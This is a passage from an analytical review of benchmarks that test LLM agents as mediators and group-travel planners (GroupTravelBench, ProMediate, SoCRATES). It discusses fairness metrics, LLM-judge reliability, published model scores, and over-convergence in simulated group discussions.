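| Fairness ratio | 25 | 30 | 78 |
| Jain's index (out of 100) | 82 | 84 | 99 |
| Worst-off score | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Nash score | 7.11 | 6.69 | 7.96 |

Plan A has the highest average, but plan C scores best on every other measure. Plan B is no better than plan A for anyone, yet it has a higher fairness ratio and Jain's index. Measures of equality can reward levelling down, so a benchmark that uses one should also report how well people did.

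Jain's index can also make an uneven plan look balanced. According to *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, which proposed the index, it cannot fall below 75% when the highest allocation is three times the lowest. GroupTravelBench's ratio would give such a plan a fairness of only 33.

Nash welfare needs positive numbers, because two negative scores have a positive product. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark based on two-player games, therefore subtracts each player's lowest possible payoff before multiplying. In GroupTravelBench, a member's lowest possible score would come from a plan that broke every limit, included everything the member objected to and met none of their wishes. The builders should calculate this score from the original table, because otherwise each compromise would change it.

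*GT-HarmBench* also shows why the choice of score matters when somebody yields. In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, the total payoff is often the same whether both players cooperate or only one concedes, but the worst-off player's score and Nash welfare are higher when both cooperate.

A trip can also be scored more simply, because it is a package of many items. *Enumerating Fair Packages for Group Recommendations* (2021) calls a package *m*-proportional for a person if they like at least *m* of its items. A travel benchmark could report the share of members who get at least two of their original firm wishes. This score would miss much of the detail, but a traveller could understand it immediately.

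### Which rule people consider fair

Choosing between these measures is partly a question of values, and people's answers depend on the group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) gave 284 participants the ratings of ten restaurants by invented groups of five people. Each participant judged one method's recommendations for four groups: one with similar tastes, one with different tastes, one with a single dissenter and one with two opposing camps.

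On a scale from −3 to 3, the average fairness rating was 0.61 for letting members choose in turn, 0.51 for picking the highest total, 0.48 for least misery and 0.20 for picking the restaurant with the highest rating from any one person. The method had no significant effect on perceived fairness overall, but its effect differed significantly between types of group. A language model that chose a rule for each group had the highest average, 0.82. In groups with two camps, it did significantly better than the highest-total rule.

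The participants' ratings suggest that a single formula is unlikely to match people's judgement in every group, so GroupTravelBench could report results separately for groups with one dissenter and groups with two camps. Software can identify both from the preference tables. The participants were outsiders judging fictional people, so their ratings do not show how a dissenter would feel about being outvoted.

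Language models may also lean towards one rule by default. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) compared four models' group recommendations with standard rules. Three consistently produced results similar to picking the highest total, and the paper recommends testing models against several rules. GroupTravelBench reinforces this tendency by telling agents to maximise the sum of everyone's scores, so a low fairness score may show that an agent followed its instructions. GroupTravelBench's builders could test this by telling the agent to protect the worst-off member and rerunning the same tasks.

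### Comparing a plan with the best one available

None of these measures shows how much better the agent could have done. A group utility of 8 might be excellent for a group with few wishes and poor for another. Cheng and colleagues could not convert utility to a scale from 0 to 100 because there are too many possible itineraries to search for the best one.

It may be possible to score a plan against an exact result when the task is small. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact results for small games in which several parties make binding commitments. It then adds up how far each party's payoff is from what that party would get under exact play. For larger games, it measures the total gain over a baseline in which nobody negotiates. It also describes how a solver can find the outcome with the highest total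 or the highest product of payoffs, ignoring the order in which the parties negotiate.

GroupTravelBench has 74 tasks for groups of two. For the shortest ones, a solver could search a limited list of attractions, restaurants and trains for the best valid itinerary, first with the original preferences and then with every combination of compromises that the willing members would accept. Comparing the results would show how much persuasion could add to what planning alone could achieve.

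If nobody yields, the best total for the Xi'an trip is 3, because the agent can send Jun elsewhere while Mei visits the wall. The total rises to 4 if Jun agrees to yield. An agent that skips the wall gets 2, losing one point by overlooking the option to split up and another by not asking Jun to yield.

The value of asking still depends on how much weight the score gives to consent. If Jun's agreement cancels only half of his loss, taking him to the wall totals 3, the same as splitting the group, so persuasion adds nothing.

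## Scoring the mediation with consensus tracking and model judges

ProMediate and SoCRATES both use an LLM judge, a language model that grades a conversation against written criteria, because neither benchmark produces an itinerary that software could check. The judge estimates how far the parties agree at each point, as a consensus score from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). GroupTravelBench also has a judge, which grades how well the agent handled the conversation and how considerate its plan is.

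### Tracking agreement turn by turn

In ProMediate, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores agreement in two steps. First, after each turn, it writes a short description of the speaker's stance on every topic the speaker mentioned. If the physician in the hospital case says that voluntary consultation might be tolerable, that becomes the physician's stance on consultation. The speaker's previous stances on other topics remain unchanged. Liu and colleagues use only the spoken words because a party's private thoughts may differ from the attitude the others perceive.

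GPT-4.1 then compares the stances of each pair of parties on each topic. It gives the pair a rating from 0 to 1 on five dimensions:

- whether they share an overall goal
- whether they understand the problem in the same way
- whether they accept the same terms
- whether their tone is cooperative and open to compromise
- whether they make decisions in a similar way

The pair's score is the average of the five ratings, and the group's score is the average across all pairs. Only one dimension concerns the terms of a deal. Suppose the physician and another committee member both want to restore the hospital's reputation and speak politely, but reject each other's proposals. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 would give them a score of 0.64, although they have settled nothing. Liu and colleagues also tried a single overall rating and found similar trends, but plotted them for only two negotiations.

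The benchmark's main outcome is consensus change:

consensus change = average score over the last ten turns − average score over the first ten turns

If a group averages 0.35 at the start and 0.50 at the end, its consensus change is 15 percentage points. Averaging over ten turns smooths out brief swings, but a mediator that helps within the first ten turns raises the starting figure and so lowers its own result.

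ProMediate measures the effect of a single intervention by comparing trends. Software fits a straight line to the topic's scores over the five turns before the mediator speaks, and another to the five turns after:

mediator effectiveness = slope after the intervention − slope before it

Suppose agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.42 over the five turns before the mediator steps in, a drop of 0.02 per turn, and then rises to 0.46 over the five turns after, a gain of 0.01 per turn. The mediator's effectiveness is 0.03, even though agreement is still lower than when the decline began. Some of this improvement may not be due to the mediator, because scores that dip by chance tend to recover without help, and mediators often step in after a dip.

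### Scoring a topic only when it moves

Yun and colleagues argue that ProMediate's method adds noise. The method carries old stances forward, but it re-rates agreement on every topic at every turn, including topics nobody is discussing.

In SoCRATES, the judge reads the finished conversation once for each topic. It picks out the turns where the parties discuss that topic or change position, rates agreement from 1 to 5 at each of those turns, and notes each party's position. The last rating carries forward until the topic comes up again. Software converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them across topics.

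In the hospital closure dispute, the operator and the regulator might settle emergency care at turn 12 and then argue about a public apology for 20 turns. SoCRATES keeps the emergency care rating fixed during that argument. ProMediate would rate emergency care again each time it scored the conversation, so the rating could change even though neither party had mentioned it again.

Yun and colleagues have the judge read the whole conversation first, then instruct it to rate each turn using only what the parties had said up to that point. Because the judge has already read the ending, it could still rate earlier turns as more promising, or more hopeless, than they were.

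SoCRATES compares the final score with the final score from a matching run without a mediator:

consensus gain = 100 × (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

If the parties reach a consensus score of 0.4 by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the remaining 0.6 gap, so the gain is 33. Dividing by the remaining gap makes easy and hard disputes more comparable. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is half as large but gives a gain of 50, because less disagreement was left to resolve.

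The formula treats harm less evenly. Suppose a dispute has four topics, and without a mediator the parties agree fully on three and almost fully on the fourth, for a score of 0.9375. If the mediated run ends at 0.75, the gain is −300. If the parties had agreed fully on all four without a mediator, the formula would divide by zero, so Yun and colleagues would report the plain difference, −0.25 for the same mediated score. A slightly better result without the mediator would thus make the mediator's failure look far smaller. Such cases should be rare in the original scenarios, which were included because they stalled, but they could affect averages in easier conditions.

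Two further measures score single interventions. Intervention timeliness starts at 100 when the mediator responds immediately to a drop of at least 0.1 in consensus, and loses 10 points for each turn of delay. Intervention effectiveness is the percentage of the remaining gap to full consensus that closes over the next five turns, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 20. Neither measure subtracts the change that would have happened without the intervention. The mediator may also speak again within those five turns, so the same rise can count toward the effectiveness scores of both interventions.

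### Checking the scores against people

Liu and colleagues asked computer science students to check ProMediate's scoring. Three students judged each item, and the majority vote decided the result. In 200 cases, the students judged 83.5% of the extracted stances correct and 11% wrong, and answered "maybe" for the remaining 5.5%. Most of the errors were stances the model had made up. A false stance can affect many scores, because it stays on record until the speaker returns to the topic.

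The students also compared 200 pairs of snippets, each pair from a single negotiation, and said whether agreement had risen or fallen. Their answers matched the direction of ProMediate's scores 91% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In a harder test by Yun and colleagues, two graduate students rated agreement from 1 to 5 in 1,844 snippets from 144 mediated conversations. The students were not professional negotiators, although Yun and colleagues call them experts. A researcher trained in negotiation and diplomacy supervised them. The team then calculated how closely other ratings correlated with the students' average. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

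| Source of the ratings | Correlation on all snippets | Correlation on final snippets |
|---|---|---|
| SoCRATES's judge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ProMediate's judge | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A judge can be right about direction 91% of the time and still have a correlation of 0.37, because a correlation across many conversations also depends on using the same scale in all of them. In this invented example, people and a judge rate two negotiations from 1 to 5:

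| | People, early | People, late | Judge, early | Judge, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Negotiation B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The judge's scores correctly rise in both negotiations. But they don't reflect that the parties in B were much closer to agreement throughout, so their correlation with people's scores across the four snippets is only 0.45.

Large differences between snippets are easy to spot, and Liu and colleagues do not report how far apart their paired snippets were. The SoCRATES test includes many small changes between neighbouring snippets, where ProMediate's scores jumped up and down.

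The SoCRATES test also suits SoCRATES's own judge. When the parties did not mention a topic, the students carried its previous score forward, as that judge does. If a topic is settled early and never comes up again, one correct rating counts as a match in every later snippet. The students also recorded which option each party supported, whereas ProMediate's score includes tone and shared goals, so part of the gap reflects a different definition of agreement. The crowdworkers' low correlation suggests that the students had learned a particular way of applying the rubric, which a judge with similar instructions could match more easily than an untrained person.

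These advantages probably don't explain the whole gap. SoCRATES's judge also did much better on the final snippets, and it kept its lead when Yun and colleagues used a Qwen model for both methods (0.79 against 0.42 on all snippets). The judge is likely the better tool for tracking whether parties accept the same terms.

ProMediate's noisier scores may still be good enough to compare mediators over many runs, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. In another benchmark, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that talk with a user, the judge agreed only moderately with people on the coherence of individual dialogues (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But it ranked pairs of competing systems in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time.

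Some of SoCRATES's measures depend more than others on the choice of judge. When Yun and colleagues rescored the conversations with the Qwen model, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.86 for intervention effectiveness and 0.79 for consensus gain, but only 0.41 for timeliness. Timeliness depends on the exact turn at which a drop appears, and two judges can easily disagree about which turn that is.

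### Grading how the agent behaved

GroupTravelBench's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, does not track agreement. It rates each run from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

| Aspect | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Whether prices, places and times come from search results |
| Tool use | Whether searches have a purpose and the agent uses what it finds |
| Interaction | Whether questions are natural, specific and well paced |
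| Conflict coordination | Whether the agent notices conflicts, mediates fairly and considers quieter members |
| Humanization | Whether the plan allows for meals, rest, variety and special needs |

The judge must cite specific turns as evidence. Cheng and colleagues tell it to ignore anything that software already checks, such as formatting and the arithmetic of the timetable. A second judge then reviews the reasoning and gives it a mark from 1 to 5, which scales the result:

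judge score = 100 × average of (rating − 1) / 4 × second judge's mark / 5

Ratings of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 give a score of 75 if the second judge awards full marks, and 60 if it awards a 4. The second judge can lower a score but not raise it. If the first judge rated an agent too low and the second judge marked down that rating as unfair, the agent's score would fall further.

The second judge gave full marks to 98.4% of 15,596 evaluations, so it reduced scores by only about 0.4% on average. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the first judge's reasoning is almost always sound. But both judges are the same model and may miss the same errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate how consistent judges are when one answer dominates. A more informative check would be to give the second judge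 some deliberately flawed evaluations and see whether it marks them down.

The comparison with people is stronger evidence. Three annotators rated 100 runs on the same five aspects. The judge's ratings differed from an individual annotator's by 0.77 points on average, while the annotators differed from their own median by 0.62. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judge adds only a little to the disagreement among people.

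Two annotators in this study differed by about 1.24 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The 0.62 is smaller because it is the average distance from the median, which each annotator's own rating helps to set. With three raters, the average difference between pairs is always exactly twice that distance. If three annotators give 3, 4 and 5, for example, their distances from the median are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, and the differences between pairs are 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33.

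*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a judge with people in an equivalent position. One of its methods treats the judge as an extra rater and compares its agreement with each person to the agreement between pairs of people. GroupTravelBench's judge does well on this comparison, with an average error of 0.77 against people's 1.24. However, a judge that gave nearly everything a 4 could also have a low error without being able to tell good mediation from bad. The paper uses a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and a similar figure for GroupTravelBench would help to rule this out. Separate figures for each aspect would also help, since the published errors do not show how well the judge assesses conflict coordination.

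### One-sided deals and poor plans

A consensus score rises by the same amount whether both parties compromise or only one gives in. Suppose again that in the hospital closure dispute, the operator puts 50 points on investment and 10 on accountability, while the regulator does the reverse. Both put 20 on emergency care and 20 on staff protection.

In a balanced deal, the operator gets its way on investment and emergency care, while the regulator gets its way on accountability and staff protection. Each side wins topics worth 70 points to it. In a one-sided deal, the regulator gives in on everything, so the operator wins topics worth 100 points to it and the regulator wins none. If both parties clearly accept the terms, both deals get the top rating on every topic, a final consensus score of 1 and a gain of 100.

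ProMediate has the same weakness, and its tone dimension may even reward a party for giving in politely. SoCRATES already collects much of the information needed to detect a one-sided deal, because its judge records each party's stance at every rated turn. Researchers could compare these records with the parties' starting positions and use the 100 points to estimate how much each side gave up.

A good conversation can also lead to a bad plan. In GroupTravelBench, GPT-5.1 had the second-highest judge score of nine models, at 85.2, and nearly matched the leader on interaction and conflict coordination. But it came fifth on group utility, and only 1% of its plans passed every validity check. The judge's score may still be accurate, since the judge was not supposed to look for those faults, but it can't replace a check of the itinerary.

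### Why highly rated interventions may have no visible effect

ProMediate measures the effect of each intervention and also rates its quality. GPT-4.1 scores the mediator from 1 to 5 on how well it handles differing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, skipping any problem that is absent. Liu and colleagues call the average score "mediator intelligence". Across individual interventions, its correlation with mediator effectiveness was 0.01, so a highly rated intervention was no more likely than a poorly rated one to be followed by an improving trend.

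Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that entrenched parties resist. The second is that good mediation may bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers consensus for a while but leads to a sturdier agreement later. They call this "constructive friction" and point out that consensus often fell right after highly rated interventions. They also cite negotiation research that treats the quality of the process and the outcome as separate.

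Both explanations are plausible, but the measures may also be too noisy to reveal a relationship. Most of the quality ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to compare with other measures. The human check on these ratings does not rule out noise. After Liu and colleagues grouped the scores into low, medium and high, people and the model agreed in 90% of 587 cases, but they would agree about that often by chance if both rated 95% of interventions as high.

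Mediator effectiveness is probably even noisier, because it is the difference between two slopes, each based on only five scores. If each consensus score had an independent random error of 0.05, the difference would typically be off by about 0.022 per turn. The average effects in ProMediate's main comparison ranged from 0.002 to 0.020 per turn, so the error for one intervention could be larger than the effect.

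Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than random. If the true correlation were 0.4, and the reliabilities were 0.5 for the quality ratings and 0.1 for the effects, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.09.

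Researchers could test these explanations on the stored conversations. If resistance is the reason, quality and effect should be more closely related in accommodating groups than in competing ones. If constructive friction is the reason, consensus should dip after good interventions and then rise above its earlier level, though detecting this would require a window longer than five turns. If noise is the reason, averaging several judges' ratings of each conversation should strengthen the correlation.

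## What agents have scored and what explains it

The published scores date from October 2025 for ProMediate, May 2026 for GroupTravelBench and June 2026 for SoCRATES. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores do not show what current agents can do. They are still useful for explaining why agents score high or low.

### One clear leader in group travel

Cheng and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of the 650 tasks, for 1,950 runs per model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on every quality measure except plan validity:

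| Model (May 2026) | Group utility | Preference completeness | Group fairness | Valid plans | Judge score | Tool calls per task | Runs that produced a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64 | 54.2 | 8% | 92.3 | 33.8 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31 | 52.1 | 7% | 57.3 | 20.0 | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30 | 44.9 | 12% | 62.2 | 23.8 | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 7.35 | 26 | 49.0 | 3% | 45.4 | 8.6 | 99.9% |
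| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31 | 48.1 | 1% | 85.2 | 12.3 | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 | 21 | 41.9 | 1% | 43.7 | 20.3 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 6.20 | 18 | 48.6 | 1% | 21.3 | 3.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 6.12 | 18 | 41.7 | 1% | 22.9 | 30.1 | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 5.72 | 22 | 47.6 | 0% | 24.8 | 3.3 | 100% |

Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead. For the four models with published figures, the standard deviation of group utility across the three trials was at most 0.17, and the gap between first and second place was 0.81. The stored search results do not seem to have distorted the scores either. A language model made up a plausible result when an agent's search had no match in the store, as happened in about 62% of GPT-5.1's searches and 33% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. But when Cheng and colleagues reran four models with live search tools, group utility changed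 by no more than 0.07.

GPT-5.1's fifth place is harder to interpret, because it ran without a separate reasoning stage and most of the other models had one.

Several models are missing from the table because they could not use the tools reliably. MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid tool calls, Llama 3 rarely produced a tool call that worked, and two larger Qwen3 instruct models kept repeating the same searches. GroupTravelBench can measure how well an agent mediates only if the agent can manage a long series of tool calls.

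### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro led

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also obtained the most compromises, 0.65 per task, learned about twice as many of the members' preferences as any other model, and made the most tool calls. Across the nine models, group utility has a correlation of 0.81 with compromises, 0.83 with preference completeness and 0.60 with tool calls. Because these behaviors tend to occur together, nine averages are too few to show whether asking members to yield itself raises group utility.

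Cheng and colleagues report a higher correlation for tool calls, about 0.85, and conclude that "tool grounding drives planning quality". Their figure covers only eight models and appears to leave out Qwen3-4B (instruct), which made the second-most tool calls but had the second-lowest utility. More searching does little good if an agent doesn't use what it finds. The correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.88 without Qwen3-4B (instruct) and 0.60 with it.

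The scoring rules allow a rough estimate of how much the compromises contributed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained 0.35 more compromises per task than Qwen3.6-Max. If each one saved two points in an average group of 4.2 members, the extra compromises added 0.35 × 2 / 4.2, or about 0.17, to its group utility, which is only a fifth of its lead over Qwen3.6-Max. By the same calculation, extra compromises account for about 6% of its lead over GPT-5.1.

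Most of the lead probably came from knowing more of the members' wishes and including them in the plan. Researchers could test this by giving every agent the complete preference tables at the start, then running the tasks once with compromises allowed and once without. Any difference between the two sets of runs would show how much compromise helps an agent that already knows what everyone wants.

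### Conflicts the agents could not see

An agent can't mediate a conflict if it has heard only one side. If an agent is equally likely to learn each preference, independently of the others, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a completeness of 64%, would know both sides of 41% of conflicts (0.64 × 0.64). GPT-5.1, which had the next-highest completeness at 31%, would know both sides of about 10%. Tasks have 7.5 conflicts on average, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would know both sides of about three per task and GPT-5.1 fewer than one.

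By this estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained a compromise in about a fifth of the conflicts visible to it, and GPT-5.1 in about a third. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore have obtained more compromises because more conflicts were visible to it, even if it was no more likely to try to mediate them. The estimate is crude because members object when a proposal breaks a firm preference, which can reveal a conflict the agent had missed.

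Some agents learned little beyond what the members volunteered. The opening messages reveal one to three of each person's 23 or so preferences, or 4% to 13%. Qwen3-30B, which averaged half a round of conversation, finished with 18% of them. Completeness fell in larger groups even for the leading agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 76% in groups of two to 57% in groups of six.

### Missing plans and missing taxi rides

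Qwen3.5-Plus failed to produce a plan in more than a quarter of its runs, mostly because it kept repeating the same search until the software ended the run. The published description does not specify how Cheng and colleagues scored these runs, and the ranking depends on that scoring.

If they left these runs out, the published figures are averages over finished plans and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the best ones. If they scored them as zero, dividing each figure by the share of runs that produced a plan gives a different order:

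| Model | Published group utility | Utility per finished plan, if missing plans scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 11.79 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 11.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 10.50 |

If unfinished plans were scored as zero, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led because it nearly always finished. The three lowest fairness scores belong to models that often failed to produce a plan, which suggests that failures did count as zero, but those models may instead have written less balanced plans. It would help to publish the completion rate and the average score for finished plans separately.

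The low validity scores also have little to do with mediation. The most common fault by far was leaving out a journey within a city, such as a taxi ride from a museum to a restaurant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or roughly 22 times per run, and a single omission makes a plan invalid. The next most common fault was a journey that started somewhere other than where the travellers were. Timetable clashes and visits outside opening hours were much rarer.

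Mediation affects these errors only indirectly, because splitting the group creates more journeys to write down. Software could fill in the missing journeys and recheck the plans, which would show how many had a workable timetable and how many had deeper problems.

### When a mediator helped and when it got in the way

In ProMediate, Liu and colleagues compared groups without a mediator to groups with one of two mediators, both running on GPT-4.1. The generic mediator used two simple prompts, one to decide when to speak and one to decide what to say. The social mediator first looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, poor reasoning and communication problems. If these seemed urgent enough, it drafted three responses and chose the one it rated best.

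The table shows how much the consensus score rose, in percentage points. Each figure is the average of 30 conversations, five for each of the six cases:

| Conflict mode (October 2025) | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator | Social mediator minus no mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 | +3.85 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 | −4.24 |
| None assigned | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 | +0.03 |
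| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 | +3.82 |

In groups whose members tend to avoid conflict, both mediators did worse than no mediator, and the more elaborate one did worst. Part of the reason may be constructive friction, since these members leave the hardest topics alone until a mediator raises them.

The turn-taking rules may also contribute. The mediator's turns replace the parties' turns, so a mediator that spoke 20 times in a 100-turn run would leave the parties 80 turns to reach agreement. Giving the parties the same number of turns in both conditions would show how much of the loss comes from this.

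Liu and colleagues conclude that the social mediator is more effective with competing parties than in the easier modes, where its frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is already forming. Results for the avoiding groups support this, but in accommodating groups the social mediator's gain over having no mediator was almost exactly the same as in competing groups.

These differences could also be partly due to chance. The published results are averages with no measure of spread, but if individual conversations had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 30 conversations each would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance alone could then explain a difference of around four points.

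The comparison between models is even less certain because it uses only one case. As social mediators, o4-mini raised consensus by 9.34 points, GPT-4.1 by 8.99 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.71. GPT-4.1 also judged the quality of the interventions, scoring its own 4.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.87 for o4-mini's and 3.79 for Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-4.1 may have been the most skilful mediator, but it may also have favoured its own style. A judge from another developer would help settle this.

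### Eight mediators in SoCRATES

Yun and colleagues tested eight mediators on 40 disputes under 15 conditions, or 600 runs per mediator. The table gives each mediator's average consensus gain across all conditions and its median gain over three runs of the disputes in their original form.

| Mediator (June 2026) | Average gain, all conditions | Gain on original disputes | Share of turns on which it spoke | Timeliness |
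|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 48.4 | 22.6% | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 46.6 | 22.6% | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 16.1% | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 55.8 | 20.8% | 76.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.0 | 44.4 | 16.4% | 79.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 20.4 | 35.4 | 14.6% | 72.0 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 32.3% | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 40.3 | 31.1% | 84.6 |

The project's leaderboard lists the same eight mediators. Yun and colleagues did not test the strongest models available in June 2026 as mediators, so the top score of 34.4 was not the limit of what models could do even then. For example, they used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios but only its smaller version to mediate.

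The two mediators that spoke most often had the best timeliness and the lowest average gains. This is partly because of how timeliness is scored, since a mediator that spoke at every opportunity would respond immediately to every drop in consensus and score 100, whatever it said.

The ranking also depends on the type of dispute. Qwen3-235B was the best mediator on the original disputes but fourth overall. When a third party joined, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell much more than Qwen3-235B's. Every mediator did worse when both parties were emotionally volatile. Average gains ranged from 41.3 in transactional disputes to 16.6 in disputes within organisations.

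Results for one model in one domain need particular caution because each average covers only five underlying disputes. Qwen3-30B, the weakest mediator overall, had the highest gain of all in healthcare (48.6) and a negative gain in transactional disputes (−7.9). The formula allows very large negative gains, and a few of these could pull down the average for a whole domain.

### Why accommodating parties produce opposite results

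In ProMediate, consensus rose most in accommodating groups. But in SoCRATES, making the parties accommodating lowered every mediator's gain by 13.8 to 66.8 points compared with the original disputes. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, from a gain of about 56, so its gain with accommodating parties must have been negative, meaning the parties ended further from agreement than they did without a mediator.

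The baselines explain part of this contradiction. In ProMediate, accommodating groups' scores rose by 18.74 points without a mediator, 83% of their rise with the social mediator. SoCRATES does not count progress that groups would make without a mediator toward the mediator's score.

But the baselines don't explain everything, because the social mediator still added 3.85 points in accommodating groups after subtracting the unmediated result. Dividing by the remaining disagreement, as SoCRATES does, doesn't remove the contradiction either. Liu and colleagues don't report the starting levels for each mode, but if every ProMediate group had started at a consensus score of 0.5, the social mediator's gains on SoCRATES's formula would still be largest in accommodating groups, at about 12, compared with about 9 in competing groups, 0 in groups with no assigned mode and −13 in avoiding ones.

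The way SoCRATES scores disputes that settle without help could explain more of the difference. When an unmediated run ends in full agreement, the mediator can score zero at best, because nothing is left to improve. Suppose a mediator has a gain of 50 on each of the 40 original disputes. If accommodating parties fully settled 20 of them by themselves, and the mediator did as well as before on the other 20, its average gain would fall to 25.

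Disputes that almost settle without help can have a larger effect on the average gain. One run with a gain of −300 instead of zero lowers the average of 40 runs by 7.5 points. A few such runs could make the average negative even if the mediator helped in most disputes.

Selection may also exaggerate the drop, because Yun and colleagues kept only original disputes that failed without a mediator but did not filter the accommodating versions in the same way. Competing parties lowered gains by a similar amount, between 18.9 and 64.1 points. These parties are less likely to settle without help, so selection and genuine resistance better explain that drop.

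SoCRATES's stronger definition of "accommodating" may also matter. If both parties put the other's interests first, both may give up their own positions and fail to settle on either, much as the suggestible agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept swapping numbers.

The final consensus scores for SoCRATES's accommodating disputes, with and without a mediator, would settle much of this. If most unmediated scores are close to 1, the formula explains much of the drop. If they are well below 1 and the mediated scores are lower still, the mediators hindered agreement. Researchers could also apply both benchmarks' formulas to both sets of stored conversations. To test the effect of how each benchmark defines accommodating parties, they would need to rerun SoCRATES with ProMediate's milder instructions for those parties.

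## Whether simulated people yield as real people do

Rerunning the simulations could show why ProMediate and SoCRATES disagree about accommodating parties, but researchers have to compare simulated groups with groups of people to learn which benchmark is closer to real life. The comparisons so far suggest that language models often agree with one another too easily, though perhaps not on every kind of question.

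### Simulated copies of real groups

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions from 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one controversial statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Over three rounds, every participant wrote a short post and chatted for four minutes with each of the other members in turn. Before and after the discussion, participants privately rated their agreement with the statement on a six-point scale.

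The researchers then had language models play the same participants. Each model received one person's demographic details, opening opinion and first post, and the models continued the discussion by themselves. Their opinions converged more than the human groups' did. Training three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, but the models still changed their opinions differently from people.

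Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, ran a similar comparison on a puzzle with a right answer, the Wason card selection task. People see four cards, each showing a letter or number, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice is to turn over every vowel and every odd number, and most people get it wrong.

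The human data came from 500 recorded group chats. Shao used 400 of them only to choose the settings and kept 100 for the test. Each participant in those 100 groups was represented by one simulated member. That member received the answer the person had given before the discussion and was instructed to defend it. The simulated members could see the cards and the rule, but not the solution or anyone else's starting answer. They could speak or stay silent in each round, and each had to submit an answer at the end.

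DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all the members, once in an ordinary chat mode and once in a mode that reasons before replying. The simulated groups reached full consensus, where everyone gave the same final answer, right or wrong, in 86% of cases in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, compared with 24% for the human groups they copied.

That last figure depends on how Shao counts the human answers:

| Human answers counted | Groups | Full consensus |
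|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only the answers that people submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the record carried their last selection forward to the end. One silent member with an outdated answer is enough to break a unanimous result. Counting only submitted answers removes this problem and more than doubles the human figure. All simulated members had to submit an answer, and only 0.2% of them stayed silent.

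The fairer comparison therefore leaves a gap of 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode, instead of 62 and 72. The result is almost the same in the 45 groups where everyone posted. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the data, which weakens them somewhat, but the comparison planned in advance found a gap in the same direction, and the 95% confidence intervals are well above zero.

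The excess agreement also persisted when every discussion ran to a fixed length, and when words such as "maple" and "lantern" replaced the letters and numbers. With those words, 74% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. A different model, Qwen3-14B, reached full consensus in 65.7% of groups, lower than DeepSeek's figures but higher than every human figure.

### Giving up an assigned position

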